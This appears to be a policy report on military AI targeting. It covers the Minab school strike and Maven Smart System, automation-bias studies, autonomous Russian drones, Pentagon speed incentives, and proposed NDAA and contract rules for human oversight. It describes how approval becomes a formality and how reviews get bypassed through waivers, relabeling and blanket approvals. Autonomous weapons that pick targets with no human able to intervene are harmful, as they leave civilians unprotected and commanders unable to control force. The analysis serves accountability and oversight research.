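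*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation that gave Maven a larger part, citing people involved in the unpublished review. These sources said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some of these staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

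These accounts are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In all of them, the false label came from a database that people maintained. Bloomberg adds that Maven passed the error on and that people trusted the result. It did not report that Maven misread an image of the school or that software ordered the attack. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than the reporting. No public evidence connects Claude to this target. It is also not known whether the military would have struck the building without Maven, since the error was already in its records.

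Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It still can't correct the official databases. For a reviewer with seven minutes, a good warning could be more useful than twice as much time. But reviewers may also take the absence of a warning to mean that a target is safe to approve, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before Minab.

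### Does earlier analysis make up for a short final check?

Defenders of the current process can reply that the last few minutes are only a small part of the judgment behind a strike. Semafor reports that the military builds target lists over years, that lawyers scrutinize them, and that people review them again a day or two before an attack. On this view, an officer who spends seven minutes on a target that analysts have studied for months is confirming a careful decision, and it would be wrong to compare this with an Israeli officer giving 20 seconds to a name that a computer produced.

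This is a strong reply for a missile factory or an air base, which does not move and usually keeps its purpose. It also explains how US forces could hit 1,000 targets in a day without having approved them all that day. But it depends on the old analysis still being true. At Minab the error came from the earlier analysis. Legal review alone could not have corrected it, because a lawyer told that a building is a naval facility will reasonably conclude that it is a lawful target. A later review adds protection only if the reviewer has newer information or looks for some.

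US doctrine provides for such a check, called "target vetting," which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder notes that it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment to do so.

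Earlier analysis helps much less with targets that appear during a fight. In 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that, according to the only survivor, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The commander made a separate decision about a single target, which is the kind of approval most people have in mind, but had only minutes, very little information and no existing file on the vehicle.

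Shabibi also looked for evidence that Maven had made US strikes in Somalia safer for civilians and found none. This is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

### How approval can remain while its meaning changes

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. The commission, a group of House members concerned with human rights, listed the "erosion of meaningful human control" among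 its reasons for holding the hearing.

Just Security reports that nearly all the military AI bills now before Congress require some form of human control but don't say how much time, information or independence the person needs. Without that detail, a law or contract can keep the word "approval" while the activity it describes changes. This has already happened in four ways.

Human approval can shift from individual targets to whole lists. Officers told +972 Magazine that commanders gave general permission to use Lavender's lists early in the war, and that officers then spent seconds on each name. In the Iran campaign, Bloomberg's sources said, Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. A commander can approve a list with care by studying the method behind it and testing a sample of the entries, but a sample of 50 from a list of 1,000 would miss a single mislabeled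 school 95% of the time.

President Trump's June memorandum defines controllability in terms of monitoring and correcting a system rather than approving its actions. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require that operators be able to activate, terminate or disable a system, though it would also make them assess whether its outputs comply with the law. The power to stop an attack is valuable, but a distracted officer who would delay a strike that needs approval would let through one that goes ahead unless someone objects. The officer also needs a reason to object. At Minab, commanders could have removed the school from the target list at any time before the launch, but most of the people involved seem not to have known that it was a school.

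Human approval can mean setting the parameters for selecting targets rather than choosing each target. Lavender gave people scores, so someone had to decide how high a score made a person a target. According to +972 Magazine's sources, moving that threshold changed the number of people on the list. One such decision can affect thousands of people whom the decision-maker never considers individually. Autonomous weapons go further, because the people who launch them set the limits and the software picks the particular victim. Pentagon policy can permit this. The commission's hearing record includes a New York Times article from August 24 about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians.

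Human approval is a judgment made before a strike, but it also becomes a way to assign responsibility afterwards. When asked about AI's role in a strike, officials and companies tend to point to the human who made the decision. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Amodei answered similarly about Minab, and Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to "an unnamed 'human.'" David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though this was his own assessment, not a finding.

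They are probably right that a person approved the target, and the law holds people responsible for attacks, whatever software they use. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

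But an officer can be responsible for a decision without having had a fair chance to get it right. If the last officer in the process had a few minutes, an outdated label and a recommendation from Maven, punishing that person would not fix the database or restore the civilian-harm team. It might also protect the senior officials who set the pace and cut the staff. Holding people responsible afterwards can improve later decisions only if investigators establish who knew what, and the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly who approved the school as a target.

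## Why does pressure for speed weaken human oversight?

Armed forces hurry for several reasons, and each weakens oversight differently. Some threats arrive faster than a person can react. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Software proposes targets faster than people can review them. Commanders fear an enemy who acts sooner, and higher output brings funding and promotion. These causes need different remedies. For example, more staff would shorten a queue of targets awaiting review but would not help a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile.

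### Fast threats and long queues

A missile detected 25 kilometers from a ship and flying toward it at 1,000 meters a second will arrive in 25 seconds. If the ship's interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has 15 seconds to notice it, identify it and fire. A practiced crew might manage this against one missile, but probably not against four at once. This is why navies have used automatic defenses such as the Phalanx gun for decades.

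According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, the rules let US Army air-defense crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but give them less freedom to do so against aircraft and cruise missiles, which fly more slowly. The article calls for rules that allow faster responses to these too, as AI gets better at telling threats apart. That would extend the case for automation to situations where a crew has some time rather than almost none, and where the object on the radar is more likely to be a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

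Software has sped up every step of targeting except human review, so targets queue up and reviewers run short of time. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets an hour and five reviewers each spend ten minutes per target. Together they clear 30 an hour, so 240 are waiting after eight hours. The commander can double the number of reviewers, accept the wait, send reviewers only the strongest proposals or ask for five-minute reviews. Shorter reviews need no extra people and cause no delay, and the records will still show a human approval for every target. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine are an extreme version of the same choice.

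### Jamming and the drone without an antenna

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the operator can no longer steer the drone, approve its attack or call it off. A military that wants the attack to succeed anyway has to give some of the operator's work to software on board.

Until recently, Russia and Ukraine had used that machine-vision software on a large scale only at the end of a flight, to lock onto a target an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report of August 24. Suppose a drone flying at 30 meters a second locks onto a truck 600 meters away and then loses its link. The operator chose the target but can't call off the strike during the last 20 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck.

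Ukrainian investigators say Russia has now gone further. On July 6, one of the Russian drones attacking a gas station in Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the July 6 drone held images of the terrain for navigation, and the investigators said its code showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize and attack. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May.

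The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering these drones at the end. How the software selected its targets is less certain, because outsiders have only the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. The reporters photographed the minicomputers in two similar drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The case also doesn't show that the software selected particular people to kill. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same findings, says the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the gas station and its debris killed the three civilians.

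Even the label "fully autonomous" is debatable, though nobody can call off the drone's attack after launch, whichever label applies. The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a gas station, where it picks its final target, such as a propane tank. If it can attack only that station, the Pentagon might classify it as semi-autonomous, because the operator has arguably selected the target and the software only the aiming point. If it will attack any similar tank it comes across, it is autonomous.

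A drone that flies without a radio link gives the enemy no link to jam and no transmissions to detect. Price and export rules seem unlikely to stop other forces from copying the idea. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers. Russia and Ukraine also each have a reason to keep testing because the other is doing so. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

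### Do people under pressure trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn studied it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

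Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more trusting of AI before further training makes them more careful. But these figures include cases where the advice was right, so they don't show how often it misled people.

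*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes directly. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18%.

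The study also reports that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in 44% to 45% of trials. This may mostly reflect how the researchers counted, rather than a strong distrust of machines. They treated any failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that they included people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in roughly four out of nine, which makes about 520 trials. The study counts 516, so it seems to have excluded almost none.

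The cadets' results are encouraging, but they come from a 12-minute survey and may not hold for officers at the end of a long shift. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The West Point test also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made that kind of error before the strike on the school in Minab, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

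Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a test of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. One possible reason the cadets did so much better is that they had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a recommended target sees the machine's answer first.

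The evidence on time pressure itself is mixed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. A simulated recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, then showed its answer. Participants changed their own answers more often after two seconds (17.7% of trials) than after ten (14.8%). When the system was wrong, their accuracy dropped at all three viewing times, by 44% in the two-second trials and 31% in the ten-second ones. The difference between those drops was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe.

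Extra time helps only if the reviewer has evidence to check a recommendation against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone campaign with 135 participants. They saw eight images marked as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each, then had to recall the mark on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, slightly above chance. They could think for as long as they liked, but they couldn't look at the marked image again. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting, but the results suggest that reviewers with plenty of time may still defer to unreliable advice if they have no independent evidence.

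### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Units had also routinely relied on the automated settings.

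The Patriot's computer classified the returning Tornado as a radar-homing missile flying straight at the battery. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no response. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms. They fired, but the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

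The crew had a veto, but to use it they needed a reason to doubt the symbol on their screen, another source of information, and the confidence to let a possible missile keep coming. They had a deadline only because the computer had mislabeled a friendly aircraft coming home as a missile. A real missile would have left them about a minute. The aircraft posed no danger, so they could have watched it for as long as they wanted, but the false label made them believe they had no time to check what it was.

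Supervising a machine is hard because a person who has been watching passively must understand a situation and take over within seconds. Freedburg (2017) finds that operators in accidents with Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets couldn't switch quickly enough from monitoring to directing. When a crew has too little training to recognize a false alarm, requiring its approval before a weapon fires can make little difference.

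Stress can also make people reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule telling crews to distrust the computer would not have prevented this, although it might have saved the Tornado.

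### How the Pentagon rewards speed

In combat, it is often reasonable to fear a faster enemy. If the enemy can find and hit a rocket launcher within two minutes, a launcher crew that takes ten minutes to choose its own target may not survive to fire. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. But militaries don't know precisely how fast their rivals are, so they can fear falling behind however fast they become.

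The Department of War strategy of January 2026 extends this reasoning from the battlefield to the office. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war." The strategy also contains incentives:

- The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, must rank many of the department's AI projects by "speed and impact" and report on them monthly.
- How much people use an AI system, and its effect on missions, will largely determine its future funding.
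- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.
- Officials who refuse the CDAO's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

Suppose two headquarters use the same targeting software. One accepts 950 of its 1,000 recommendations in a day, while the other accepts 600, rejects 100 and sends 300 back for newer imagery. A count of approved targets makes the first look more productive, although the second may be catching serious mistakes. The strategy's measure of mission impact could also reward accuracy, but only if officials define it that way.

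The same official, Emil Michael, receives many of these reports and refusals. Under the strategy, he also had to set up the Barrier Removal Board. He is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, so he has to remove obstacles quickly while also judging whether a weapon should face them.

Hegseth's complaint about delay has some merit. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that the Pentagon has long used too little AI. A slow approval can leave troops with an old model that makes more mistakes than its replacement, and an 11-month wait doesn't make a security review more thorough. But Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the Pentagon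 now treats as operational risks. Testing takes time partly because testers need to see a system fail, and a shorter test in fewer conditions will find fewer failures.

On September 28, Hegseth applied the same thinking to weapons that shoot down drones, in a memo that requires the officials who review them to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memo targets slow safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals. The memo also orders a single approval process that would clear tested software for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months.

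According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the corrected guidance, dated November 5, tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. A reviewer's refusal is therefore reported to an office whose job is to speed things up, while approving a weapon too quickly may draw no attention unless the weapon causes an accident.

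The memo corrects an imbalance in safety reviews, which ordinarily record the dangers of using a weapon but not the danger to people who have to go without it. The memo keeps the legal reviews, and the fast software process covers only systems that have already passed testing. Because the targets are machines, a mistaken shot is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken airstrike, though it could still hit a civilian aircraft near a base.

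On September 30, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the military's drones and other autonomous weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its "service-like authorities" and new career specialties for people who work with these weapons. A preparatory team, Project Agincourt, will try to move money and purchasing decisions closer to front-line units. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own part of the command. The Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress.

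Officers whose promotions depend on autonomous weapons will have a stake in the weapons' success, and a front-line unit that buys its own drones may have few testers or lawyers nearby. But the new specialties could also improve oversight. People who spend a career with these weapons can learn how they fail, which the Patriot crew did not know.

### Ways around a slow check

When a check is slow and the work is urgent, people look for a way around the check. Often they aren't breaking any rules, and they usually mean no harm.

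The simplest way around slow approvals is to use an unapproved tool. An analyst who has waited six months for translation software may paste a document into a public chatbot. The analyst's superiors then have no log of what the chatbot produced, even if the translation ends up in a target file. Faster approvals can reduce this temptation. The January strategy offers the Pentagon's three million staff an approved alternative, GenAI.mil.

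Offices can also ask for a waiver. Waivers are useful because no rule anticipates every emergency, but they can become routine, especially when a board meets every month to grant them.

A third possibility is that an office describes the system differently, because a deadline gives it a reason to prefer the description that requires the fewest reviews. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover decision-support software, and it exempts semi-autonomous drones from its senior review. Both labels may be accurate, but a crew in combat may later use the drone in a way the description didn't cover.

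Blanket approvals let one decision cover many later uses. The January strategy encourages offices to accept security approvals other offices have already granted, which saves them from examining the same program repeatedly. But a program secure enough for a supply depot may still be too unreliable to rank targets.

Waivers, new labels and blanket approvals all satisfy the paperwork rules, so a contract that requires only compliance with Pentagon policy would permit most of them.

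### When does physics set the deadline?

Slower decisions are not always safer. A base commander who waits for permission to shoot down an armed drone may lose soldiers, and a rocket launcher that escapes during a legal review can fire again. Human checks can also introduce errors. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people helped by the machine were right 78.9% of the time, while the machine alone was right 92.3% of the time. The machine helped people most when they had the least time. AI can also give commanders more time for judgment, as long as they don't use all of it on more targets.

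These arguments are strongest when nobody on the defending side can change the deadline. Many military deadlines are at least partly a matter of choice:

| Situation | What sets the deadline | What could give people more time |
|---|---|---|
| A missile is approaching a ship | Its speed, and how far away the crew detects it | Radar that sees farther |
| A drone loses its link near a target | Jamming, and the decision to let it attack without a link | Programming it to wait or return, which may mean losing the target |
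| A rocket launcher is about to drive away | The enemy crew | A second drone to follow it |
| A building is on the list for the first day of a war | The commander's plan | Checking it earlier or striking it later |
| New software is waiting for approval | Pentagon managers and the number of testers | More testers |

Even the time the crew has to respond to the missile depends on earlier decisions. If an aircraft's radar had detected the missile 200 kilometers from the ship, the crew would have had 200 seconds instead of 25. Better warning costs money, and a military that doesn't buy it will have a stronger case for automation later.

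A commander can choose whether a drone turns back or continues when jamming cuts its link. A drone that turns back is easy to defeat, and one that continues is much riskier over a city than over open sea.

Rushed checks are hardest to justify when the target is a fixed building. Commanders can have good reasons to hit many buildings in the first hours of a war, before the people inside leave or the enemy moves equipment out, but those reasons don't justify rushing the checks beforehand. At Minab, reviewers could have compared the database with a recent photograph long before there was any time pressure.

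## What would make safety conditions enforceable?

A safety condition is enforceable if its wording is clear, someone other than the user can discover a breach, and the user faces consequences for a breach. As far as the public can tell, no Pentagon AI contract meets all three criteria. Congress could partly meet them by requiring records, tests and incident reports for all suppliers' products at once. Contracts could add further requirements, with some loss of speed and secrecy.

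### The Senate committee's rules on autonomy

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has two sections on autonomy. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and targeting software, and section 1653 covers the chain of command.

Section 1647 makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while providing appropriate human oversight. It then requires several features "to the maximum extent practicable":

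- operators can supervise a weapon during its mission;
- they can intervene or stop the use of force at any stage;
- they can take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the weapon;
- they get enough information about its status and logic to understand what it is doing;
- the system keeps records of target selection data, its decision logic and the operators' actions.

The first three apply only "when appropriate given system design." A manufacturer could build a drone with no radio link, to protect it from jamming, and argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. The same section also requires "a means for human intervention" to deactivate systems that misbehave, without that qualification, which seems to rule out the drone. The Pentagon would probably argue that the qualified rule prevails because it is more detailed.

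The bill's rule on records lacks the qualification about design and may help enforcement the most. Records of operators' actions could show whether anyone opened the evidence for a target. The records must be detailed enough for a later review of compliance, but the bill gives nobody outside the Pentagon a right to see them.

The section would also cover software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, because it applies to AI that helps validate a target, decide whether to attack it, locate it or plan the attack, in operations involving lethal force. Much of Maven Smart System does this. But the bill also copies the directive's exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," and the Pentagon could claim that Maven qualifies. That argument would be weak, because it would exempt most of the software that the bill had deliberately added.

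A loophole in the definition of an autonomous weapon looks more serious. Under the bill, using "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a "target class" that an operator chose before launch doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. A munition that searches a valley for any radar of a certain type counts as autonomous under the directive, but under the bill the Pentagon could call that type of radar a target class and skip the review. The loophole may not cover this munition, because terminal guidance normally means steering during the last part of a flight, and the munition searches for half an hour. A separate exception covers terminal guidance only toward an individually designated target, so the drafters may not have intended the wider exception.

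### What the bill does with "human judgment"

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The bill creates two levels based on how dangerous a failure would be, and they mainly determine how much testing a system needs. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life if they fail, while Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The levels do not appear to define how much human judgment is appropriate, so an officer could satisfy Level 2 with 20 seconds per target as easily as with 20 minutes.

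Software belongs in Level 2 if it uses certain legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. The definition doesn't mention civilian deaths, so officials would have to argue that a targeting program that mistakes schools for barracks has failed at its mission, though that would be a reasonable argument.

The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the section as putting the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into statute, but the bill would also change who approves them. Currently, three senior officials must agree before development and again before fielding. The bill would give both decisions to the under secretary for research and engineering, or to someone the defense secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The present under secretary is Emil Michael, who also had to set up the Barrier Removal Board.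 Keeping a second approver from another office would add little work and would protect against a reviewer under orders to hurry.

The review would become stricter in other respects. Approvals would expire after three years, and many weapons that passed the old review or were exempt from it would need a new one. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the directive's waiver for urgent military need would survive, because the Senate text doesn't address it. But under one sentence in the text, nothing in the section prevents rapid deployment of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The Pentagon could treat that sentence as a general wartime exemption, without having to request or report a waiver.

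Section 1653 gives the Pentagon 180 days to issue regulations that keep an identifiable human chain of command behind every use of force. After a strike, investigators must be able to work out who made the decision. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, said the concern behind such rules is that autonomous systems might kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

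Naming the decision-maker doesn't give that person time or evidence. Another part of section 1653 addresses this problem more directly by requiring exercises that assess automation bias and test whether commanders and operators can question or override a system. Organizers could plant ten false targets in a list of 200 and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Bans, tests and incident reports

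Section 1647 has three prohibitions, all subject to exceptions in other statutes. The first and plainest bars the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose the targets.

The second prohibition concerns surveillance of people in the United States. It bars monitoring and data analysis that the Constitution doesn't permit, "regardless of the origin of the data used," but exempts activities that follow applicable law. If an agency may lawfully buy and search location records, the ban probably doesn't stop it from using AI to do so. The third prohibition repeats the directive's standard, forbidding the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment.

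Testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that each system covered by the bill works against enemies who adapt, and that testers look for unexpected behavior. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If costs per test stayed the same, the office could run only a third as many thorough tests. The rest would have to wait, be shortened or go to testers elsewhere, whom the bill lets the director designate. According to the House Armed Services Committee, a House subcommittee draft would create a central repository of test facilities and allow regional test hubs, which would help testers find a range or laboratory but wouldn't replace the testers themselves.

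The bill would also set up a central repository for failures and near misses. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. For example, an officer who rejected a target listed as a barracks because it had become a school could have to report the error. Over a year, such reports might show which database or model causes the most mistakes.

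The Senate wants the repository to follow aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. NASA collects American aviation reports and removes identifying details, so pilots can admit mistakes to someone other than their regulator. But the Pentagon would run this repository itself. The bill calls for a way to report concerns about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal, but a junior officer might still hesitate to send a report up the chain of command that approved the strike.

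### How the other bills differ

The committee's text largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, according to the Arms Control Association. It also takes substantial parts from another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026) on June 4 to set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force.

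Kelly's contribution to the committee bill requires "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee's definition of that term includes the power to supervise and intervene only "when appropriate given system design." O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore go too far when they write that the requirement would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, by blocking the removal of people from the process of attacking a target. The memorandum also didn't order the Pentagon to remove people.

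Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is stricter on nuclear weapons because it would ban AI from targeting them as well as from deciding to launch them. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess whether a system's outputs comply with the law. The Arms Control Association finds the committee text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, including those by Schiff and Senator Elissa Slotkin.

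The House left more to the Pentagon. Its version would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year of enactment, including procedures to identify the commanders and operators responsible for using force. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a related House section on AI-enabled targeting and planning systems and another on reporting and fixing AI incidents. The House approach would let officials adapt the rules as technology changes, but it would also let the Pentagon, which wants the weapons, write most of the limits on them.

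### The final bill in December

The Senate committee approved its bill 18–9 in June, and the House passed its own in July. On December 8 both armed services committees released text for a final law, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a 4,110-page House bill and a Senate plan to combine the NDAA with other legislation, including a government funding measure.

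The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) calls its text negotiated language, but the announcement doesn't list which AI provisions the negotiators kept. It is therefore unconfirmed whether sections 1647 and 1653 are in the final law, and the June wording is evidence only of what the Senate committee wanted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains acts on forests and water projects. Few members will base their vote on the autonomy rules in a package that size. This helps the rules pass if they are in the text, but it also makes them easy to trade away beforehand.

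### Contract terms that someone could check

A contract can address the known weaknesses of one product, whereas a law has to cover thousands of systems. The terms below mostly concern how the military uses a model and what records it keeps. The Pentagon could accept many of them without giving up its any-lawful-use clause.

Clear definitions would prevent some disputes over whether a breach has happened. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on when policy "requires human control," a phrase the parties could read in several ways. A contract could instead define approval as a decision by a named officer who has the power to refuse, has opened the evidence for that target and has seen the date of the latest image. Approving 300 targets with one click would then be a breach, even if every target was lawful. Definitions reveal no secrets, because the parties write them before any operation. They slow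 negotiations, though, and a commander may face a case the drafters didn't foresee. This definition of approval, for example, would need an exception for incoming missiles.

Logging review times can help identify approvals that have become a formality. A five-minute minimum for each of 1,000 targets would require about 83 hours of work, or seven people each working a 12-hour shift. That is a modest number of staff for a large air campaign, but the minimum could cause a fatal delay if one officer has to approve a strike on a rocket launcher that is about to move. Because reviewers can leave a page open while doing something else, the log should also record which evidence they opened and how many proposals they rejected.

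The Pentagon could keep the raw logs secret and give the company a few figures three months later, such as the median review time and the share of proposals that reviewers rejected. Even these might reveal how strained a headquarters was, so a longer delay may be necessary in wartime.

Auditors with security clearances could examine the records that a company isn't allowed to see. They might come from GAO, which already audits the Pentagon for Congress, or from a firm that both parties accept. They could limit their reports to whether they found a breach and how serious it was. If 2% of uses broke the terms, a random sample of 150 uses would include at least one breach about 95% of the time. An audit of that size would almost certainly miss a single breach among a million uses, so auditors would also need to follow up complaints and news reports.

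Auditing after the fact doesn't slow an operation, but it makes secrecy harder to keep because more people would see the records. Clearances also take time. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. An auditor whom the Pentagon chooses and pays has a reason to please it, so the contract should give the company a say in the choice.

Notice of policy changes would help when a contract refers to rules that one party can rewrite. The contract could list every directive it depends on and require the Pentagon to tell the company about changes and waivers. The Pentagon already has to inform the defense committees about changes to Directive 3000.09, so a second notice would be little extra work. A company lawyer with a security clearance could receive classified notices. Requiring notice before a change might delay urgent changes, but a deadline of 30 days after the change would avoid that.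 Notice would give the company a reason to renegotiate, or to ask questions before supplying its next model, though it wouldn't by itself let the company block a change.

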